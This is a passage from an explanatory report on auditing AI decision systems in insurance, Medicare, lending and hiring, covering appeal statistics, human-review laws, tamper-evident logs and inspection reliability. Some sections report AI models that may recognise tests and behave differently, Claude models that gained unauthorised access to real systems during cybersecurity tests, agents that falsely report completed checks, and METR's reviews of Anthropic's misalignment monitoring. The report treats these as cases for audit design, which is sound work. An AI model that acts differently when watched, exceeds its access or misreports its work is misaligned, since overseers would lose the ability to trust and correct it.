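The 80% rate covers only refusals that were appealed, and the roughly 307,000 that were overturned make up about 10% of all refusals. Nobody re-examined the 2.8 million unappealed refusals, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from about 10%, if all of those were correct, to about 98%, if all were wrong. Some successful appeals also included records that the insurer had not seen the first time, so its original decision may have been reasonable.

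People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the true error rate lower than 80%. But illness, poverty or a confusing letter can stop someone with an excellent case from appealing. The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026) gives the example of a refusal that tells a disabled patient only that her condition "does not meet medical necessity". This doesn't give her a specific reason to rebut. The memo also points out that some harm from algorithms appears as a statistical pattern across many patients, which no single patient can notice.

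The remedy is to review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. By checking 300 of them, independent doctors could estimate the share that were wrong to within about six percentage points.

### The dispute over nH Predict

A widely repeated claim about UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, has the same selection problem. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, software that compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care she will need after leaving hospital.

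Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other families sued in November 2023. They allege that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict to override doctors and that 90% of the resulting refusals were wrong.

That 90% is the share of appealed refusals that were overturned, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of refusals were appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, 20 would be appealed and 18 of those appeals would succeed. What this implies about the other 9,980 refusals depends on who appeals. The table assumes that every appeal is decided correctly.

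| How likely wrongly refused patients are to appeal, compared with correctly refused ones | Share of all refusals that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 90% |
| 3 times as likely | 75% |
| 9 times as likely | 50% |
| 81 times as likely | 10% |

An error rate of 90% would mean that wrongly refused patients are no more likely to appeal than correctly refused ones, and a rate of 10% would mean that they are far more likely to, both of which are equally hard to believe. The true rate could be almost anywhere in between, and even a rate in the middle of that range would be alarming.

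How staff used the projections may matter more than the error rate. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts an investigation by the news site STAT, which found that managers had set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. If the goal applied to each patient, a clinician could change a 20-day projection by less than five hours. Even if it applied to the average across patients, it would penalise clinicians who often disagreed with the software. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide, and UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies almost all the allegations.

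No court has yet decided who is right. *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* (Becker's Payer Issues) reports that in February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The contract claim rests on plan documents that promised decisions by clinicians (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*), so an insurer that had promised less might have been harder to sue.

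In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of internal documents. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gives the families until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients as a class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. By then more than five years will have passed since UnitedHealth refused to cover Lokken's care. A lawsuit may compensate patients and show how a system works, but it is too slow to restore anyone's care.

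### Medicare's WISeR programme

Traditional Medicare rarely required advance approval until January 2026, when the government began a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there now need approval for selected services that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine. Six technology companies assess the requests and may use AI to do so.

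Hanson (2026) explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that each company earns a share of the money Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. As safeguards, a human clinician must review every refusal, poor scores on quality measures reduce a company's pay, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

That last penalty is weak if few patients appeal. Suppose they appealed 12% of wrongful refusals, the overall rate in Medicare Advantage, and always won. The company would still be paid for the other 88%. Wrongful refusals would stay profitable unless the company lost its payment and also paid a fine of more than seven times that amount whenever a patient won. It would be simpler to pay a flat fee per request, as the Gujarat experiment did for each audit.

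Appeals also depend on decisions being issued, and letters from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, show that many decision letters were late or missing in the first months. In February CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days when the limit was three. It told Zyter, the Arizona contractor, that no decision letters had gone out. In March it questioned the pattern of refusals by Virtix Health in Washington and complained of blank or incomplete letters. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog, and Zyter blamed technical problems and a rushed start.

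The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained these letters by suing the government. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages from an earlier release, which include reports of patient harm. Hanson cautions that the letters don't establish that anyone lost care they needed. But in a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval.

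The pilot has clearly reduced treatment. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett's JAMA study of the first six months. Relative to other states, use of spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% and use of other targeted services by about 20%, with no significant change in services outside the programme. But the study cannot determine whether patients needed the care they missed, as the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* acknowledges. Some of the fall may come from doctors who stopped requesting approval. Those patients have no refusal to appeal, so even a good record on appeals would not cover them.

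WISeR was still running in early December 2026 and is due to last until the end of 2031. The GAO found in May that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up a repeal, and a House committee's attempt to cut off the programme's funding stalled. The current spending law expires on 11 December, which gives opponents another chance.

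### Legal rights to human review

A person's right to have a human reconsider an AI decision depends on where she lives and what the decision is about. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, as refusing a loan normally would.

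The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards of its own. Article 22 also places tighter limits on decisions that use health data.

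The word "solely" could have made the right easy to avoid, since a company might have an employee approve whatever the software produced. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender makes the final choice.

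American rights come mainly from the states. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law applies to software that processes personal data and "materially influences" important decisions. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists lending, insurance and health care among the areas covered.

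After a bad outcome, a person in Colorado will be entitled to an explanation, a chance to correct her data, and "meaningful human review", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). These rights are broader than those in Article 22 in one respect, because they can cover decisions that a person made with the software's help. Like most appeal rights, however, they don't address harmful approvals.

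California has a narrower rule for health insurance. Since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or other qualified professional, not an AI system, may refuse care as medically unnecessary. State rules of this kind generally don't bind Medicare Advantage plans, which follow federal law. Federal rules also require a suitable health professional to review such refusals, so the patients suing UnitedHealth already had a formal right to human review.

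A legal requirement for a human reviewer can be almost useless unless it specifies what the reviewer must do. Potter describes a lawsuit alleging that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, refused claims in batches at about one a second. California's privacy regulations, which apply to automated decisions from January 2027, set a more useful standard. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the software's output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who spends one second on a case could not consider the other information. Much medical and banking data falls outside the state's privacy law, but an operator anywhere could adopt the same conditions.

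## Auditing the whole system and its records

A system audit examines an agent's decisions together, along with its instructions, its software versions and the people who handle its escalations. Auditors can check whether the agent refuses some kinds of patients more often than others, or whether it became stricter after a software update. Nobody hearing a single patient's appeal checks for these patterns, and if she wins, the result shows only that one refusal was wrong. Second opinions and samples of single cases have the same limit.

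### What single cases cannot show

Suppose a lending agent refuses 10% of applicants from one ethnic group and 13% of applicants from another with similar finances. Each refusal may look defensible on its own, since a borderline application can reasonably go either way. An auditor would need about 1,770 decisions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A busy agent makes that many in a few hours, but a reviewer who reads 100 files a month would need about three years to read them.

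Gradual drift is also easier to see in the full log. If an agent that makes 20,000 decisions a day normally approves 72% of requests, chance moves the daily rate by only about 0.3 percentage points, so a rise to 75% would stand out within a day. The higher rate might be correct, for example because a group of healthier patients has joined, but the auditor would know which files to read first.

An auditor can test a software change by running the old and new versions on the same saved cases. If the versions disagree on 40 of 2,000 cases, doctors can read those 40 in under seven hours, whereas reading all 2,000 would take 333 hours. Language models sometimes answer the same question differently, so the auditor should run each version several times. This test can't find mistakes that both versions make.

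An audit can easily miss a weak escalation rule if it checks only whether the agent followed its instructions. For example, if a rule sends patients to a doctor when their systolic blood pressure is 180 or higher, a patient who reports 176, 178 and 179 at three successive renewals never reaches a doctor, even though the agent followed the rule. The auditor has to ask whether 180 is a sensible limit and whether the decision should depend on earlier readings too. She should also follow escalated cases to the end, because escalation does little good if the patient then waits a week for a doctor and runs out of tablets.

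### The steps of an audit

The table sets out an audit in order, with an invented example.

| Step | What happens | Example: an agent that renews prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and criteria | The buyer or regulator decides which decisions and software versions to cover, and what counts as failure | All requests from January to June, including abandoned ones; harmful renewals must be below 0.1% |
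| Access | The operator provides the records and systems the auditor needs | The full request log, the agent's instructions, the history of changes and a working test copy |
| Tests | The auditor analyses all the records, reads a sample and tries difficult cases | Doctors re-read 3,000 random renewals; the auditor compares refusal rates by age and sex |
| Findings | A named person signs an opinion that includes what the auditor could not check | Two harmful renewals, both of blood thinners for patients with kidney disease, so the rate could be as high as 0.2% |
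| Remedy | The operator fixes the cause and finds the people affected, and the auditor confirms it | The operator searches all past renewals for the same mistake, contacts the patients and adds a new escalation rule |
| Publication | The auditor or regulator publishes the criteria, methods and results | A public report without patients' details |
| Repeat | The auditor returns at set intervals and after important changes | Once a year, and whenever the operator replaces the underlying model |

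The criteria need to be set before the tests begin. Otherwise the operator can argue afterwards that a bad result was acceptable, or the two sides can end up in a dispute like the one Upstart and its monitor never resolved.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a similar procedure for auditing agents. They begin with an inventory of the agent's tools, its access rights and the systems it can change, which an outsider can compare with the organisation's own security settings. They also insist that a named person with the authority to withhold the audit opinion sign it, even if AI systems did much of the testing.

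An operator has an interest in calling every update minor, so somebody else should decide in advance which changes require a new audit. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes such a rule for American government agencies. Each agency would keep a dossier on every AI system it uses in its decisions, covering the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If an update in effect changed the rule the system applies, the agency would have to go through a new legal process. A regulator could use the saved-case test to set a practical threshold, requiring a new audit whenever an update changes more than, say, 1% of the answers, or any answer about a high-risk drug.

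### How much the auditor can see

Access can stop at the agent's answers, extend to the operator's internal records, or include the model itself.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submit invented cases and change one detail at a time, such as the patient's age | How the agent treated real people, and whether they got the same version |
| Internal records | Study real decisions, instructions, complaints and software changes | How the model would handle situations that have not yet come up |
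| The model itself | Run it without its usual filters, read its unedited reasoning and examine its internal workings | What happened in practice, unless the auditor also has the records |

Querying a system takes little effort and can reveal discrimination clearly, because the auditor can submit two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. But a system may behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test, a fraud that American regulators exposed in 2015. Language models can sometimes recognise tests too, even when nobody designed them to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the AI developer's assessment of the dangers of its own models, lists as a limitation that such recognition may be more common than the company believes.

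For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, test internal models and read their raw reasoning. A company that builds a prescription agent on another firm's model may be unable to give auditors this access because it doesn't have it. But the internal records are probably the most useful part of most audits of working agents, because they contain the decisions that affected people.

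### Who could have altered the evidence

An auditor may have full access to records that somebody has rewritten. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade evidence separately from access, according to who could have changed the evidence without detection. They combine these grades with the grades for control described earlier.

| Grade | Evidence | Who could still falsify it undetected |
|---|---|---|
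| 0 | The agent's own account of what it did | The agent, its operator or its provider |
| 1 | Ordinary logs that the provider controls | The operator or the provider |
| 2 | Signed logs that reveal later tampering | The provider, by inventing a record before it enters the log |
| 3 | Records produced in protected hardware | Someone who breaks the hardware's own security |

An agent's own account of its actions is weak evidence, even if nobody intends to deceive. A language model may produce a plausible report that it checked a patient's allergies without having checked them. An ordinary log of the database query is better evidence, but an employee with the right password could add a missing query after the patient falls ill.

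A tamper-evident log makes it much harder to change old records without being detected. The software calculates a short code from the contents of each record, combines the codes into a single value and regularly sends that value to an outside witness. If anyone later changes an old record, the recalculated value no longer matches the witness's copy. The witness never needs to see the records, so this also protects patients' privacy.

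The provider could still invent a record before sending anything to the witness. Protected hardware addresses this by running the agent in a sealed part of a chip, which signs a statement identifying the exact software that produced the record. The record may still be wrong if the agent receives wrong information. For example, if a patient uploads a photograph of her husband's pill bottle instead of her own, the signed record will contain that mistake.

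Ghanem and Al-Bander compare ordinary and tamper-evident logs using the example of an agent that matches a company's invoices to its orders and deliveries. If an operator deletes a warning from an ordinary log, no auditor, however skilled, can detect the deletion from that log, whereas a mechanical check of a tamper-evident log reveals it.

Their provisional minimums for evidence are the same as those for control. Grade 2, the minimum for high-risk systems, seems a reasonable start for an agent that prescribes or lends, because the most tempting fraud is to alter the records after something has gone wrong. But an audit's evidence is graded by the weakest record its opinion relies on, so an opinion that relies on both sealed prescription logs and an ordinary spreadsheet of complaints gets grade 1.

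### Why an intact record can be incomplete

An unaltered record can still mislead if part of it is missing. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that checked its own verification service, which recorded the contents of 3,413 web addresses. The company had to exclude 82 addresses because the software might have read only part of their contents. For 74 of these, it had stopped exactly at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A signature on such a record would be genuine but would cover only the part that the software had read. A hospital could have the same problem if its software passed the agent only the first 50 pages of a patient's file and an allergy was recorded on page 60.

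An audit can also miss whole groups of records. In 2026 Anthropic investigated cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering files for METR, Anthropic found another set of transcripts from runs with internet access that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident.

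Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for a second check by Claude, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The wider search is reassuring, although Claude was checking the work of models from its own family and may share some of their blind spots. The first search missed the fourth incident because it didn't cover the transcripts containing it, so better protection against tampering would not have helped.

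Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that every important record state whether the software finished reading, which group of cases the record came from, and what it left out and why. Without this information, an auditor should draw conclusions only about the part the record covers.

The auditor can also test for missing cases, as financial auditors do. To check that a company has recorded all its sales, financial auditors start with outside evidence, such as delivery notes, and look for each sale in the accounts. Starting from the accounts would never reveal a missing sale. For a prescription agent, the auditor could look in the agent's log for each prescription that pharmacies received. She would need another source, such as website or payment records, for requests that never became prescriptions. In Utah's pilot, a perfect log of completed renewals would leave out most requests, including any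 from patients the agent wrongly turned away.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work with Anthropic shows in unusual detail how access affects an auditor's conclusions. That work concerns catastrophic risks, but the same problems with access and secrecy could arise in a hospital or a bank.

In one section of its August report, Anthropic argues that its models posed little risk from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. One of the argument's eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. The report also contains Claude's own review of the risk assessment, and that review would get a 0 for control.

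Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's account of its evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions before publication.

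The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. As the models improve, limited capabilities will no longer be a reason to think the risk is low.

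The internal report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

There can be good reasons to withhold such examples. A published list of gaps in monitoring could help people or AI models evade it, just as publishing the weaknesses of a bank's fraud agent would help thieves. The auditor should still be free to report whether the withheld evidence made the system look better or worse, as METR did.

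Evidence left out of a report can also support the company's conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's previous risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research. METR found that Anthropic had miscounted a survey response. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The announcement came five days before the October review was published, but that review was done under an earlier arrangement, without this access.

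Two assessments followed in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. But much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

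Anyone negotiating an audit of a medical or financial agent could ask for similar disclosure rights. The contract should let the operator remove patients' details and genuine trade secrets, but not remove the auditor's conclusions or hide that something has been left out.

### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that employers use in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses a covered tool must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the results and notify job applicants. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as one of the first in the world to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias.

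The auditor compares groups by sex, race and ethnicity, using a simple measure for tools that select candidates:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it might face a discrimination lawsuit under other laws.

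In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18 of them, or fewer than 5%. Only 13 had posted the required notice to applicants.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because they largely decided for themselves whether it applied to them. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* explains that a tool is covered if it "substantially assists or replaces" a human decision. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, covering a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If recruiters treat a score as one factor among several, the employer can conclude that it needs no audit, without having to tell anyone why. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website can't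 tell whether the employer uses no such software, uses it in an exempt way, or is breaking the law.

Publishing a poor impact ratio invites lawsuits, so employers with the worst results have the strongest reason to decide that the law does not cover them. The published audits therefore probably make hiring software look better than it is.

Fines could have changed this calculation, but only if employers expected to pay them. The law allows up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of using an unaudited tool counts separately, so the maximum for a full year is about $550,000. If an employer sees a 1% chance of paying that, the expected cost is only about $5,500.

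Enforcement was weak. The New York State Comptroller audited how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that, in the December 2025 audit, the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and reviewed employers. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the state auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the department had found one.

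The department had received only two complaints about such tools in roughly two years. Complaints are a poor way to find violations here, because applicants often don't know that software has screened them, and non-compliant employers leave out the notice that should tell them. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list limited proactive enforcement among the comptroller's findings and report that the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

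The city has a similar problem with its own software. According to City & State (2026), a separate state audit from August found that the city relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used. If an agency doesn't report a tool, anyone who uses those reports to decide what to check will miss it.

A better law would cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the recruiter claims to give the score. If some uses deserve an exemption, the employer should have to register the tool and explain why it qualifies. Regulators could then check a sample of the exemptions and compare the register with the software companies' customer lists. The same approach would suit hospitals and banks, which could otherwise avoid an audit by describing an agent as a tool that only advises.

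### Rules in force or on the way

Several newer schemes require or encourage checks on AI systems or the organisations behind them. They differ in who does the checking and how directly the checks examine an agent's decisions.

| Scheme | Who checks whom | When | Does it cover a deployed agent's decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act | Usually the provider checks its own high-risk system; an outside body checks some systems | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Only indirectly, because the provider must monitor the system after sale |
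| ISO/IEC 42006 | Accreditation bodies check certifiers, which audit organisations' management of AI | Published in 2025; voluntary | No, apart from examples that an auditor may look at |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditors check large developers of frontier AI | Every year from 2028 | No |
| URAC accreditation | URAC checks health organisations that develop or use AI | Available now; voluntary | Mainly the governance around them |

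Conformity assessment is a check that a product meets legal requirements before its provider sells it or puts it into use. For most of the high-risk uses that the EU's AI Act lists, including software that judges people's creditworthiness, the provider examines its own quality system and technical documents, then signs a declaration. This is a grade 0 audit in terms of control. The obligations for these uses, like the two-person rule for biometrics, now begin on 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, they now begin on 2 August 2028, and an outside notified body usually takes part in the assessment.

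The Act would treat these agents very differently. In Europe, a prescription agent would probably count as a medical device and need an outside assessment. A system that helps arbitrators to interpret facts and law could fall within the Act's list of high-risk uses, in which case its provider would normally assess it itself, without an outside body. Software that tests company accounts is not on the list. A provider can also decide that a system with a listed use isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider has to document its reasons, which New York's employers did not have to do, but like them it makes the initial judgement itself.

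A substantial modification requires a new assessment under the Act, but changes the provider planned for in the original assessment may not count as substantial. Providers and users must keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, and other laws may require longer. A six-month minimum is too short for a yearly audit, because half of the year's records could be gone before the auditor arrives.

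ISO/IEC 42006 is an international standard that sets competence and impartiality requirements for firms that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI. A certificate can therefore give a hospital some confidence that a supplier assigns responsibility for risks and follows up incidents, but it does not establish that the supplier's agent renews the right prescriptions.

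Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful general models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits may reveal problems in a model that many medical and financial agents rely on. But the law would not require an audit of a small company that builds a prescription agent on such a model, and the developer's auditor would have no reason to read that agent's prescriptions.

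URAC, a nonprofit that accredits American health organisations, offers the scheme closest to clinical use. In *Under the Microscope*, Gaikwad (2026) describes going through what the article calls health care's first AI accreditation, and presents the programme as support for trustworthy governance of AI in health care workflows and decisions. However, an organisation that has just earned an accreditation has a reason to praise it. Good governance should make errors less likely, but a hospital with a sound committee and clear policies can still have an agent that keeps misreading one type of pill bottle.

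Despite the law's failures, audits under New York City's hiring law examine a tool's decisions more directly than any of these schemes, because auditors normally calculate their results from what the tool did with real applicants. A hospital or bank that wants an equivalent check on an agent will usually have to write it into the purchase contract. The contract should give an outside auditor the right to see the complete log and require the supplier to keep it for longer than the interval between audits. It should also require the supplier to announce each new version before releasing it, so that the auditor can test it on the saved cases first.

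## Testing whether the review works

When reviewers find no errors, the agent may be very good, or the reviewers may be missing almost everything. The number of errors they find depends on both:

share of cases where reviewers find an error = agent's error rate × reviewers' catch rate

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 decisions and find nine errors. If the agent's error rate is 0.1%, it made about 10 errors and the reviewers caught about 90% of them. If its error rate is 1%, it made about 100 and they caught about 9%. The operator would report nine errors either way. To tell which is true, somebody has to measure separately what share of errors the reviewers catch, using cases with a known right answer or a second check of the same cases.

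### Inspections of company auditors

Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created, have checked the work of American company auditors for two decades. They review parts of finished audits. They inspect audit firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year, and smaller firms at least once every three years.

The PCAOB's main figure is the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency, meaning that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it (PCAOB, *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities*, 2025). The figure measures how well auditors check, so an audit can count as deficient even if the company's accounts are correct.

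In 2025, PCAOB inspectors examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms and found serious deficiencies in 23% of those audits (Jha 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). The table adds earlier rates from the PCAOB and Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement*.

| Inspection year | All inspected firms | The "Big Four" US firms |
|---|---|---|
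| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 38% | 20% |
| 2025 | 23% | 8% |

Inspectors mostly choose audits they expect to be troublesome, so the 23% does not describe all audits. At Deloitte in 2025, they picked 48 of 64 audits by risk and 12 at random, and a team that studies particular topics chose the other four. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) warns that such a selection is not representative. The average also depends on which firms the inspectors visit. The rate at foreign firms outside the global networks was 58%, while the Big Four audit about 80% of the American stock market by value.

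The randomly chosen audits are a better guide to ordinary audits. In 2024 the PCAOB expected to report serious deficiencies in about 19% of them, compared with 37% of those chosen by risk. A year earlier the two rates were 39% and 40%, so choosing by risk had hardly helped to find deficient audits. Even the 19% is not a national rate, because both 2024 rates are below the 39% that the PCAOB then estimated for all inspected audits. They must therefore leave out some of the worst audits, probably at small firms. The random samples at single firms are also very small. None of Deloitte's 24 randomly chosen audits in 2024 and 2025 had a serious deficiency, but a true rate as high as 12% could produce that result.

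### Better audits or easier inspections

The rate for all firms halved between 2023 and 2025, which could mean that audits improved, that inspectors became more lenient, or both. EY's rate fell from 37% to 5% in those two years. EY attributed the drop to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, as quoted in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results for 2025* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

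In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, questions the firms' latest improvement. He calculates that the odds of it arising by chance are about 1 in 14,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17% instead of 8%. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission had cut the PCAOB's budget, made it reduce its staff and replaced all but one of its board members. Kramer suspects that the firms persuaded the board to remove some of the inspectors' findings before publication, although he admits this is speculation.

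The other results don't settle the matter. Among the smaller US firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, the rate fell even further, from 52% to 18%. Favours to the most powerful firms can't easily explain that fall, but either a general improvement or general leniency would. Among foreign members of the global networks, the rate rose slightly, from 24% to 26%. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* also reports a small rise in findings in an international survey of regulators, but those regulators looked at different audits.

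In October 2026 the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, said the organisation was working to identify what had produced the results. To help find out, it could have experienced inspectors re-examine a random sample of files from 2023 and 2025 without knowing the original verdicts. If they found the same fall in problems, the audits probably improved. If they found as many problems in the 2025 files as in the 2023 ones, the inspections probably became more lenient. An operator whose reviewers suddenly find fewer errors by an AI agent could run the same test on its saved cases.

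Logothetis also wants inspectors to use firms' internal assessments to identify risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He said this could let inspectors review more audits. But it would give firms some influence over where inspectors look, so the random sample would matter more.

### How weakly doctors agree about each other's work

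An inspector's verdict is worth little if a colleague would have reached a different one on the same file. In medicine, researchers have tested for decades whether doctors agree when they assess the same care. Goldman (1992) reviewed the research in *The Reliability of Peer Assessments of Quality of Care* and concluded that doctors agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

Hayward and Hofer (2001), in *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors*, asked 14 trained doctors to judge whether better care could have prevented each of 111 deaths in American veterans' hospitals. When one reviewer rated a death as probably or definitely preventable, the next reviewer agreed 16% of the time and rated it as definitely not preventable 18% of the time.

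Agreement is better where medicine has clear standards. In *Profiling quality of care* (2004), Hofer and colleagues had 12 doctors make 496 reviews of 70 patients' records. They measured reliability, which is roughly the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same records. It was 0.46 for diabetes and high blood pressure, where treatment guidelines are well developed, but only 0.16 to 0.26 for chronic lung disease and a group of short-term illnesses. (Correlation is desirable here because it comes from real differences in care, whereas the correlated errors discussed earlier came from shared mistakes.)

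Averaging several reviewers' scores cancels out some of their differences. If one reviewer's reliability is r, then for n reviewers:

reliability of the average = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Researchers often ask for a reliability of at least 0.8 before using a score to judge an individual.

| Reliability of one reviewer | Reviewers needed for 0.7 | Reviewers needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 13 | 21 |
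| 0.26 | 7 | 12 |
| 0.46 | 3 | 5 |

Hospitals rarely assign even three reviewers to a case, so one score for one case is mostly noise. An operator who wants only an agent's average error rate doesn't need 12 doctors per case, because differences between reviewers partly cancel out over many cases. But this works only if the cases are assigned at random to many reviewers. If one strict doctor scores every case, the agent's error rate will look higher than it is.

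Discussion can make reviewers agree with each other without making their reviews much more reliable. In *Discussion Between Reviewers Does Not Improve Reliability of Peer Review of Hospital Quality* (2000), Hofer and colleagues had doctors score records alone, discuss them in pairs and score them again. Reliability within pairs rose from 0.35 to 0.58, but between doctors from different pairs it only rose from 0.14 to 0.17, because each pair had settled on its own opinion. A review team that always agrees may have done the same, so its operator should occasionally send some cases to an outsider.

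Narrower questions may help more. Reviewers can answer "Did the patient have a kidney test in the past year?" from the file, whereas they may rely on personal opinion if asked "Was this renewal good care?" But with narrower questions, reviewers may overlook whatever the questions leave out.

### Why radiologists moved from scores to discussion

Many American radiology departments used to check their work by scoring it. Under RADPEER, a programme that the American College of Radiology launched in 2002, a radiologist who opened a patient's older scan for comparison also graded a colleague's original reading of it. The grades ranged from agreement to an obvious miss.

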